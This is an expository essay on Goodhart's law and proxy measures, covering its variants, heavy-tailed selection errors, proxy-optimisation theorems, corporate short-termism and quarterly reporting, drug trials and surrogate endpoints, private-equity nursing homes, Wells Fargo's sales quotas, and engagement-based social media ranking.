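In Baker's model a measure has the same flaws at every level of effort. In practice a measure may also mislead through luck, or because a pattern that held in the past stops holding. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

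The regressional variant comes from luck. Suppose a retail chain promotes the managers whose shops earned the most last year. Each shop's result M is the manager's true contribution G plus luck. The managers at the top are probably good, but they were probably also lucky, so most of them will do less well next year. If contribution and luck both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and luck is unrelated to contribution and averages zero, the best estimate of a manager's contribution is

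expected G = average + k × (M − average)

k = variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of luck)

The slope k is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M, as in any straight-line prediction. Since luck is unrelated to contribution, this covariance equals the variance of G. Because k is less than 1, it pulls the estimate towards the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

If luck varies as much as contribution, k is ½. A manager whose shop earned $200,000 more than average then contributed about $100,000 of it, and one whose shop earned $300,000 more contributed about $150,000. The chain should expect both managers' later results to fall short of these, but promoting the one with the higher result is still the better choice. With noise of this kind, stricter selection keeps raising the expected contribution.

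In the extremal variant, a pattern breaks down outside the range where people observed it. A lender might notice that, among its loans at 5 to 12 per cent interest, those with higher rates earn more. It then seeks out customers willing to pay 40 per cent. Many people who accept such a rate have no other way to borrow, and a large share of them default.

In the causal variant, somebody raises the measure directly, but this does not improve the goal. Suppose a shop finds that customers with its app spend twice as much as those without it, so it pays staff to get everybody to install the app. Regular customers had installed it because they already liked the shop, so getting somebody who visits once a year to install it adds a user without increasing sales.

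In the adversarial variant, agents want something different from the principal and manipulate the measure to get it, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did. At Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit reports, salespeople earned a commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. According to Gibbons, the company faced millions of dollars in lawsuits in 1989 alleging that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them more. At the food company Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings had grown since the previous year. They produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the company.

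Each variant calls for a different remedy. The retail chain could average several years of results to reduce the effect of luck, and the shop could offer its app to a random half of customers and compare their spending with that of the other half. Neither method would stop a salesperson from lying about the figures.

### When rare errors fill the top places

Stricter selection on a noisy measure keeps helping if the errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning extreme values are less rare.

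Suppose an investor chooses among 10,000 projects by their forecast value. The true values average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of $1 million. The forecast is exactly right for 9,990 of the projects. For the other ten, whose true values follow the same bell curve, a spreadsheet error has added $100 million to the forecast.

| Projects chosen | Average true value |
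|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | $1.7 million |
| Top 100 | $2.4 million |
| Top 20 | $1.7 million |
| Top 10 | about 0 |

Narrowing the choice from 1,000 to 100 helps, because only ten of the hundred are mistakes. But the top ten are all mistakes, so the investor would have done about as well picking ten at random. If those ten forecasts were too high because the promoters had hidden a liability, and each project went on to lose $5 million, choosing the top ten would do much more harm than choosing at random.

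*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, selection on the measure remains useful however strict it is. For example, if a hundred of the projects were truly worth $1 billion, they would outrank the spreadsheet errors. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, strict selection first becomes useless and then harmful, meaning that the expected value of the goal falls as selection tightens, in the worst case without limit.

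The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so the rule about tails is a pattern in the results so far, not a general theorem. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because to find out which case we are in, we would need to know how the errors are distributed, and that requires measuring the goal. Maier and colleagues stress this difficulty for machine learning, and it applies equally to companies.

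### What happens to everything the measure leaves out

Pursuing a measure can do harm even without luck or error. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this harm to trade-offs and illustrates them with the story of the Soviet nail factory. If planners reward the number of nails, the factory may add machines. This does no harm, because machines affect the value of its output only through the number of nails. The factory may also use smaller moulds, which produce more nails but make each one smaller. Even this does no harm if the moulds were too large to begin with.

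But managers usually make improvements that have no downside as soon as they notice them. The remaining choices are trade-offs, so any push for more nails makes something else worse. The push may still do good for a while, for example in a factory of perfectionists who make too few nails, but it does harm once it goes past the best balance.

The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a general model of such trade-offs in 2020. The philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticises it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model describes the world by a list of features, such as how cheap and how safe a product is. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a minimum level. The goal depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some.

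Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising such a proxy pushes every unmeasured feature to its floor. If an unmeasured feature, say safety, is above its floor, a company can make the product slightly less safe, which frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged. The company can then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a measured feature, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

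Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which we can read as cheapness and safety. Welfare is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The table shows one route a company might take, starting from x = y = 3.

| Cheapness (x) | Safety (y) | Welfare (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
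| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the company uses idle resources, so the product becomes cheaper without becoming less safe, and welfare rises. After that, every gain in cheapness reduces safety. The last step adds only 0.08 to cheapness and removes one unit of safety.

Minimising the unmeasured features is not always bad overall, so the two computer scientists needed a further condition, which they called compactness, to prove harm. Roughly, it means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another without welfare eventually falling below any given level. If compactness holds, maximising a proxy can push welfare arbitrarily low, provided the floors are low enough.

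Neth finds this condition too weak because the floors may not be low. A company that starts at 2 for each feature, with a welfare of 4, ends up at 4.25, a slight improvement, because safety had only 2 units to lose. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get, and a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

He proposes two conditions that fit better. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state has at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then always fails to reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves everyone worse off than doing nothing. Neither condition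 requires a precise scale of welfare, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked as better or worse.

The company that starts at 3 for each feature satisfies Actual Balance, because its welfare is already 6 and no product with zero safety achieves more than 4.25, but the company that starts at 2 does not. The same proxy can therefore harm a society that already looks after what the proxy leaves out and help one that has neglected nearly everything.

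Neth also asks when it is worth finding out the true goal. The best state in the example has both features at about 3.32 and a welfare of 6.64, which is 2.4 more than maximising the proxy gives. If discovering and pursuing the true goal uses up less than 2.4 in welfare, it beats maximising the proxy. If it uses up more, maximising the proxy is better, although a company that starts at 3 for each feature would do better still by changing nothing.

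The theorem describes where maximisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so pursuing a proxy may do good for years before it does harm. One remedy Neth considers is to pursue the proxy only until results start to worsen, then look for a better one. This requires somebody to notice in time, and harm that appears twenty years later or has several possible causes is easy to miss.

Raising the floors would also limit the damage. If the law banned products with safety below 2, the company in the table would stop at x = 4 and y = 2, with welfare of 6 instead of 4.25. Inspectors would need to check only whether a product met the minimum, not measure its full contribution to welfare.

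### What decides the matter for profit

Profit tracks welfare more closely in some decisions than in others. When a baker can earn more by baking better bread, profit and welfare point in nearly the same direction. For the factory owner choosing between designs A and B, moving from B to A raises profit by 5 but lowers welfare by 45. A company is likely to face both kinds of decision. Managers tend to make the easy improvements early, so stronger pressure for profit will probably push them towards more decisions like the factory owner's.

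The pressure to make profit is easier to adjust inside a company than outside it. A board can pay its managers a flat salary, but it cannot reduce the company's need for profit while rivals can take its customers.

The hardest thing to judge is whether the errors or the goal has the heavier tail. Carbon damage is concentrated in a few heavy polluters, as we would expect if the errors had a heavy tail. The goal, welfare, may have one too, because innovators keep so little of the value they create that some companies may add far more to welfare than their profits suggest. Allcott and colleagues covered too few companies to show which tail is heavier. For an investor, avoiding companies that lose money is therefore safer than seeking the very highest profits, which may come from an unusually valuable product or from unusually large harm to others.

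## Do ordinary markets reward short-term earnings and hidden cuts in quality?

In ordinary markets, a company's profit for one year commonly leaves out money that its decisions will bring in or cost later, and drops in quality that buyers cannot see when they pay. A company can therefore raise this year's profit by making itself poorer in future or by serving its customers worse, without polluting or breaking the law.

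### Borrowing from next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may keep damaging their companies to improve this year's earnings even if investors see through it completely. Many economists used to dismiss the complaint that stock markets make managers short-sighted. They argued that investors are hard to fool, so a manager who did such damage would only lower the company's share price.

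In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by secretly borrowing from next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Each further dollar costs more than the last, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that shareholders require, so the company is best off with no borrowing at all. Reported earnings are then

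reported earnings = underlying earnings + this year's borrowing − cost of last year's borrowing

Investors see only reported earnings. They raise the share price after a good year because it suggests more good years to come. If they treat a fraction α of any rise in earnings as permanent, an extra dollar of earnings this year raises their valuation of the company by α/r dollars, where r is the discount rate.

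The manager cares about the share price because they will soon sell a fraction π of their shares. They keep borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

where b is the amount borrowed and c′(b) is what the last dollar of it costs next year. If π is zero, this cost is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. It rises with the fraction the manager plans to sell and with the weight investors put on current earnings.

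Suppose a founder owns a whole company, requires a return of 10 per cent and is about to sell 5 per cent of her shares. Investors treat half of any rise in earnings as permanent. An extra $1 of earnings today pays her $1 in dividends and adds $5 to the value of the company, so she gets another 25 cents for the shares she sells. She bears only 95 per cent of the resulting loss next year, and she discounts it at 10 per cent. She will therefore give up as much as $1.45 next year for the last extra dollar today, although the company loses if it gives up more than $1.10.

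Suppose underlying earnings are $100 million a year, and she borrows $10 million every year at a cost of $13 million the next. She reports $97 million. Investors know what she is doing, so they add back $3 million and value the business correctly. The company is still $3 million a year poorer than if she had never borrowed.

If she stopped for a year, she would report $87 million. Investors could not see that she had stopped, so they would add back the usual $3 million and conclude that underlying earnings had dropped to $90 million. They would treat half of the drop as permanent and cut the company's value by $50 million, just before she sold her shares. She would be better off if she could promise never to borrow and investors could check that she kept her promise. Stein compares her position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players acting rationally both end up worse off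 than if they had cooperated.

The model depends on investors being unable to see when managers sacrifice long-term investment to raise current earnings. Investors can see a new factory in the accounts, but they cannot easily tell spending on customer service from ordinary running costs. If a company keeps prices low to win loyal customers, its accounts look just like those of a company with weak profits. Managers are therefore most likely to cut the investments that outsiders are least likely to notice, which makes the model hard to test with company accounts.

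### What executives admit and what they do

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives. Of these, 78 per cent admitted sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth, though most had only a small sacrifice in mind. To hit an earnings target, 80 per cent would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if it meant losing some value.

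The executives preferred such cuts to adjusting the accounts within the rules. This is bad for the company, because skipping maintenance leaves it with worse machines, while an accounting adjustment changes only the figures. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) concluded that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the period did. Survey answers are good evidence that the practice is common, but a weak basis for estimating its total cost.

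Chief executives' pay offers a more direct test. Companies often pay them partly in shares and options that they can sell only after these "vest", usually several years later. Boards usually set the vesting dates long in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how many good projects the company has at the time. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) examined 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives from 2006 to 2010 and found that when more shares vested, chief executives sold more and the growth of company investment slowed.

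A one-standard-deviation increase in the value of chief executives' vesting shares was associated with a decline in investment growth of 0.2 per cent of assets a year. That is 11 per cent of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. In quarters when shares vested, companies were also more likely to announce good news about expected earnings, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after the announcements. Lewellen says in Tuck School of Business's *Do Managers Cut Investment When They Plan to Sell Stock* that investors expect some manipulation and chief executives know it, as in Stein's model.

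Chief executives may instead have been cutting wasteful projects, or boards may have timed the awards to vest when investment opportunities were poor. Edmans and colleagues tested the second explanation by counting only awards at least two years old, since a board could hardly foresee a poor quarter so far ahead, and the pattern remained. If chief executives were cutting waste throughout the company, we might expect costs to fall relative to sales, but the researchers found no such improvement. However, they could observe only how much companies invested, not whether the abandoned projects were any good.

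*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) acknowledges how hard it is to show that such cuts reduce long-term value, so this later study examines share buybacks and takeovers, whose results are easier to follow. Both were more common when chief executives' shares vested, and more vesting was associated with worse share returns over the next few years. This is stronger evidence that the incentive costs shareholders money.

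Researchers have also compared listed companies with private ones, whose owners have no daily share price to worry about. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that listed American companies invest substantially less than similar private ones and respond less when opportunities improve. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. Asker and Ljungqvist report in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia* that the database covered around 300,000 company-years from 2001 to 2011.

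Other researchers have found the opposite. Using American tax returns, Naomi Feldman and colleagues found in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) that listed companies invested more overall than private ones, particularly in research. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after listing. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found in 2016 that listed natural gas producers responded more strongly than private ones to changes in the gas price. Asker and colleagues measured investment in fixed assets, so research spending may explain part of the disagreement. The vesting studies are more convincing because they compare a company with itself at different times.

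### Why do investors pay so much for distant profits?

Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan argues that if companies had been passing up good investments all that time, their profits should have suffered by now. Instead, profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which back young companies that may take years to make money, should also have earned exceptional returns from the projects others neglected, but Kaplan found that they had not done so consistently.

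The legal scholar Mark Roe makes a related case in *Missing the Target* (2022). Investors gave companies such as Amazon and Tesla enormous valuations long before they made large profits. American spending on research has also grown. Roe adds that when an old company pays cash to its shareholders, they can invest it in a younger one, so lower investment at one company need not mean lower investment across the economy.

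Markets can value distant profits highly even if most shareholders plan to sell soon. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can profit from a new factory before it pays off. If other investors expect the factory to do well, the share price rises now, so someone who sells next month gains from an investment that will take ten years to mature.

Stein had already answered part of this argument. A biotechnology start-up's future depends on a drug that does not yet exist, so investors learn little from its current earnings and give them hardly any weight. In the model, α is then close to zero, and the founder has little reason to borrow from next year's earnings. A mature food company's earnings are much more informative, so its managers are under more pressure to borrow. We can therefore infer little about the food company from a start-up's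 high valuation.

Stein makes a similar point about the finding that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. The founder in the example rejects any hidden investment that returns less than 45 per cent. If she announced a project that met the same standard, investors would be right to bid up the shares, but she would still have turned down many good projects.

Investors can also reward the wrong thing without being impatient. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe how investors may shift between rewarding growth and rewarding profit margins, so managers face a multitask problem like that of the salesperson who neglects care. When investors reward growth, a company may spend too much on winning customers and do too little to control costs. A high price for a fast-growing company that makes no profit therefore shows that investors look beyond this year's earnings, but not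 that they reward every investment worth making.

Kaplan's and Roe's evidence makes it hard to believe that short-termism has severely damaged the American economy. But their evidence is compatible with smaller losses spread across many companies, such as the $1.8 million a year that Edmans and colleagues found at a median-sized company.

### Would less frequent reports help?

If managers cut good investments to meet quarterly targets, regulators could require fewer reports. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead. Quarterly reporting, which dates from 1970, would remain the default (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Companies that switch would have to renew that choice every year, and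 the SEC expects each to save about $198,000 a year (Jones Day, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026).

FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, supports the plan as a step towards reducing short-termism. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that the accounting professor Tzachi Zach counted more than 170,000 original letters to the SEC by 8 August, 99.5 per cent of them against the plan. A campaign called Keep It Quarterly encouraged people to write opposing the plan, so the count is a poor guide to what investors in general think. The campaign's page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) says the SEC's chairman attributed the letters to a misunderstanding and was moving ahead with the plan.

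The SEC's plan for half-yearly reporting was still a proposal in late November. A group of professors at the Wharton business school argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, objects in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer reports would make it harder to spot trends in a company's performance.

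The evidence on whether frequent reporting reduces investment is mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Investment fell substantially after companies began reporting more often, compared with companies whose reporting did not change. But Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that British companies did not change their investment when quarterly reports became mandatory in 2007. Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, and fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015.

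Neither case closely matches the American proposal. The first is more than fifty years old, and many of the British quarterly statements contained few figures, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American reports do. The British case is still useful evidence about making quarterly reporting optional, because most companies continued it when they no longer had to.

Stein's model gives another reason to doubt that less frequent reporting would help. Managers would have fewer targets to hit, but a chief executive about to sell shares would still want a high price, and investors would have less information to detect borrowing from future earnings. In an investor survey quoted in a comment letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85 per cent of respondents said that managers' pay and incentives matter significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day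 change in reporting. The vesting studies support this view, and a board can postpone vesting dates without giving investors less information.

### Drugs whose trials outlast their patents

Even a perfectly patient owner may neglect a valuable long-term project if the law limits how long it can earn money. A patent normally lasts 20 years from application. Drug companies usually apply before they test a drug on patients, so every year of trials leaves one less year to sell it without competition.

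In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, only about a fifth of whom could expect to live five years. That trial took three years, because researchers could tell fairly soon whether the treatment prolonged life. The other took 18 years, because it enrolled men with early-stage cancer, most of whom would live much longer.

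If a company applied for a patent at the start of each trial, the first treatment would have 17 years of protection left after its trial and the second only two. American law can restore up to five years of lost patent time, but the second would still have only seven. The company would have good reason to develop the first treatment even if the second would save many more years of life.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials to data on how long patients with each type and stage of cancer survive. They found fewer trials for cancers with longer survival, and the pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Either impatient investors or patents could produce this pattern, and the study does not fully separate their effects. Private companies also did not fill the gap in cancer prevention. The approvals of all six prevention drugs that American regulators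 had approved relied on either publicly funded trials or trials that measured a quicker substitute for survival.

Such a substitute is called a surrogate endpoint. In leukaemia, for example, doctors can check blood and bone marrow for cancer cells instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Regulators have long accepted surrogates for blood cancers, and Budish and colleagues found no comparable shortage of research on blood cancer patients with longer survival. Using this comparison, they estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delays in bringing drugs to market. The estimate assumes that accepting surrogates would have had the same effect on research into other cancers, which may be easier or harder to treat than blood cancers.

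A surrogate shortens a trial, but it also gives drug companies a new proxy to pursue. In the late 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial later found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

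Cancer surrogates have also had mixed results. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad (2015) examined 36 cancer drug approvals that American regulators had based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. Later studies showed longer survival for only five and no improvement for 18. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13. Budish and colleagues recommend surrogates only where researchers have shown that they predict survival, but somebody has to run the long trials needed to show this. Governments could also pay drug developers in ways that depend less on patents.

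### Cutting quality that no contract covers

Diners soon find out that a restaurant serves bad food, but patients and prisoners may find out about poor quality too late or have no way to leave. Somebody else often pays for their care or custody. The payer can write a contract, but it can't specify everything that matters. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled the consequences in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997).

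In their model, a government can hire a private contractor to run a service such as a prison, or put a public employee in charge. The contract can specify the number of beds, but not whether guards stay calm when a fight breaks out. Whoever runs the prison can look for ways to cut costs at the expense of the quality the contract leaves out, or for ways to improve that quality.

The contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without permission and keep everything it saves. It therefore ignores the harm to quality. To earn more from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and it gets only half of what the improvement is worth. As a result, it cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change and gets at most half of the net benefit, so the employee has less reason to look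 for savings, but also a reason to avoid those that seriously damage quality.

Suppose the contractor and the employee can only cut costs, and an effort of e, measured in money, saves 4√e. The contractor keeps all the savings, while the employee gets half of the savings minus the damage to quality. The table shows the resulting welfare, which is savings minus damage and effort.

| Damage per dollar saved | Best possible | Contractor | Public employee |
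|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| $0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $0.75 | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0.19 |

The contractor makes an effort of 4 and saves 8 in every row because it ignores the damage. Its hard work is worthwhile when the damage is small, but when the damage is large, the employee's weaker incentive is better, and the contractor leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had looked for savings.

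Hart and colleagues concluded that private contractors suit services where contracts or competition can protect quality, such as rubbish collection. They also favoured contractors where improvements matter a lot, or where political favours and powerful unions make public services inefficient. For prisons, they found that private operators were about 10 per cent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. They worried that less experienced guards would use more force, and thought the case for public management was strongest in maximum-security prisons.

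A contractor that hopes to renew its contract has some reason to protect its reputation. This helps maintain quality if poor work becomes apparent before the renewal and the owner still expects to be in the business then.

### Private equity in nursing homes

American nursing homes lack several of these protections. Many residents arrive straight from hospital with little time to choose a home, and some have dementia. Public insurance often pays for their care. Private-equity firms have bought many of these homes. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years, so they have strong incentives to raise profit and limited reason to care about a home's reputation in ten years.

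Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied these purchases in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024). They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for patients who needed short stays after leaving hospital. Homes admitted healthier patients after private-equity firms took over, so a simple comparison of death rates could have hidden a decline in care.

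The researchers therefore relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home. They compared similar patients, some of whom happened to live closer to a home owned by private equity than to other homes. If distance affects deaths only through the choice of home, any difference in deaths between these patients reflects the care they received. For patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death during the stay or in the 90 days after it by about 11 per cent. In the 2021 version of the study, the estimate was 10 per cent, equivalent to about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years.

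Changes in care help to explain the deaths. Front-line nursing staff spent less time with patients, and the homes complied less well with care standards. Patients were about 50 per cent more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs. These drugs can make difficult patients easier for a short-staffed home to manage, but they increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. Meanwhile, the homes spent more on rent, interest and fees to their new owners.

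Robert Tyler Braun and colleagues (2021) found similar harm among long-term residents. Those in private-equity homes made 11 per cent more emergency visits, and had 9 per cent more hospital admissions, for conditions that good routine care can often control. But Sean Shenghsiu Huang and John Bowblis (2019), who also used distance to compare residents, found no significant decline in quality for long-term residents in Ohio. Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta found that private-equity homes were less likely than others to have confirmed cases early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

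In separate work, Gandhi and colleagues found that private-equity homes tended to add staff where local competition was strong and cut staff where it was weak. This would explain some of the disagreement, and it fits the model of Hart and colleagues, in which a strong profit incentive does less damage when competition protects quality. The study by Gupta and colleagues has the best design for measuring effects on deaths, but its result applies only to short-stay patients whose choice of home depended on distance.

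### When the measure hurts the company too

The owners of a nursing home can gain from hidden cuts in care. But at Wells Fargo, employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the hidden damage eventually cost the bank far more than the accounts earned.

For years the bank tried to sell each household as many products as possible, with a target of eight. A customer who willingly uses a bank for a mortgage, a credit card and savings is likely to be loyal and profitable, so the number of products was a reasonable proxy at first. Managers then based sales quotas on that number, and branch staff feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The bank also reported the average number of products per household to investors as evidence that its strategy was working.

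Some employees moved customers' money into the unwanted accounts to meet their quotas. In 2016 the bank identified about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised, and a wider review a year later raised the number to 3.5 million. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such practices.

The unwanted accounts earned Wells Fargo very little. The bank initially refunded about $2.6 million in fees, but paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations. Its chief executive resigned. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and only lifted the limit in June 2025.

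The bank had evidence of the problem much earlier. A 2017 report by its independent directors found that managers had set some sales goals expecting only half of the regions to meet them. As the goals rose, customers put money into a smaller share of their new accounts. The decline was a sign that the number of accounts had become a worse guide to what customers wanted, but senior managers did not respond by dropping the quotas.

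Competition can correct bad measures inside a company, as Braganza argues, but at Wells Fargo it did so slowly at best. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the bank's sales practices in 2013, the Los Angeles city attorney sued in 2015, and the bank dropped its product sales goals only in 2016, after regulators fined it. The bank remained profitable throughout, so its competitors did not force it to change.

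## Does maximising user engagement serve users?

Wells Fargo customers who found accounts they had never opened knew something was wrong. Harm from a free app is harder to recognise, because users choose to open it many times a day. The company counts an evening on the app as a success, even though the user may doubt that the time was well spent.

Advertising pays for most social media. The longer someone stays, the more advertisements they see and the more the company earns. A young company with little revenue has a similar incentive, because investors often judge it by how many people use its product and how often they return. Companies also treat engagement as evidence of what users want, since users click by choice.

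### From clicks to a feed

A social media service usually has far more posts to show than anyone could read. An engagement-based ranking system uses records of past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to respond to each post. It combines the predictions for each post into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

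Suppose a service counts one reply as ten likes. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of getting a like from the user and a 1 per cent chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. A post insulting the user's political party has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.62. The insult goes to the top of the feed, even if the user would reply only out of annoyance. If the user does reply, the system predicts a higher chance of replies to similar posts. People who post also notice what gets attention, and some will write more insults.

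### Two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a simple model to show that a company could make its users worse off by maximising engagement, even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

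In the model, a user has both impulsive and considered preferences and sees one item after another, such as a series of short videos. With probability p, a video appeals to the user's impulsive preferences, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the user decides whether to leave based on their considered preferences. While their considered interest lasts, each video is worth v on average by those preferences, and watching uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each video, that interest continues with probability q.

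The considered side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. The user then wants to leave but keeps watching until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which costs W and is worth nothing. In total,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the benefit would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

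| Impulsive appeal (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 9/10 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 9/10 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 9/10 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 9/10 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

Suppose the company starts with the videos in the first row. It can lengthen the average session from 10 videos to 15 by making them harder to stop watching, which reduces the benefit to zero, or by making them interesting for longer, which raises the benefit to 7.5. If it measures only session length, it cannot tell these changes apart. The model could also explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. As p rises, sessions get steadily longer, until the user decides the app is no longer worth opening.

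More impulsive appeal can help users, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.9 when p is 1. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to ½, so engagement is a good guide to benefit over that range. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the user watches nearly 19 videos. Features such as autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, can also help or harm users, depending on the videos.

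The videos the user watches after wanting to leave are an internality, and we cannot use the model to estimate how common they are in real life. The model also assumes that people correctly judge how much good a visit will do them. Somebody who keeps expecting to watch for five minutes but stays for an hour could lose more than the table shows.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's users wanted the tweets its ranking system chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

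On average, the tweets the system chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.75 among political tweets. The chosen tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking system slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranking system than with a chronological feed. The ranking system therefore increased the time people spent but hardly improved how well the tweets matched what they said they wanted, and for political tweets the match got worse.

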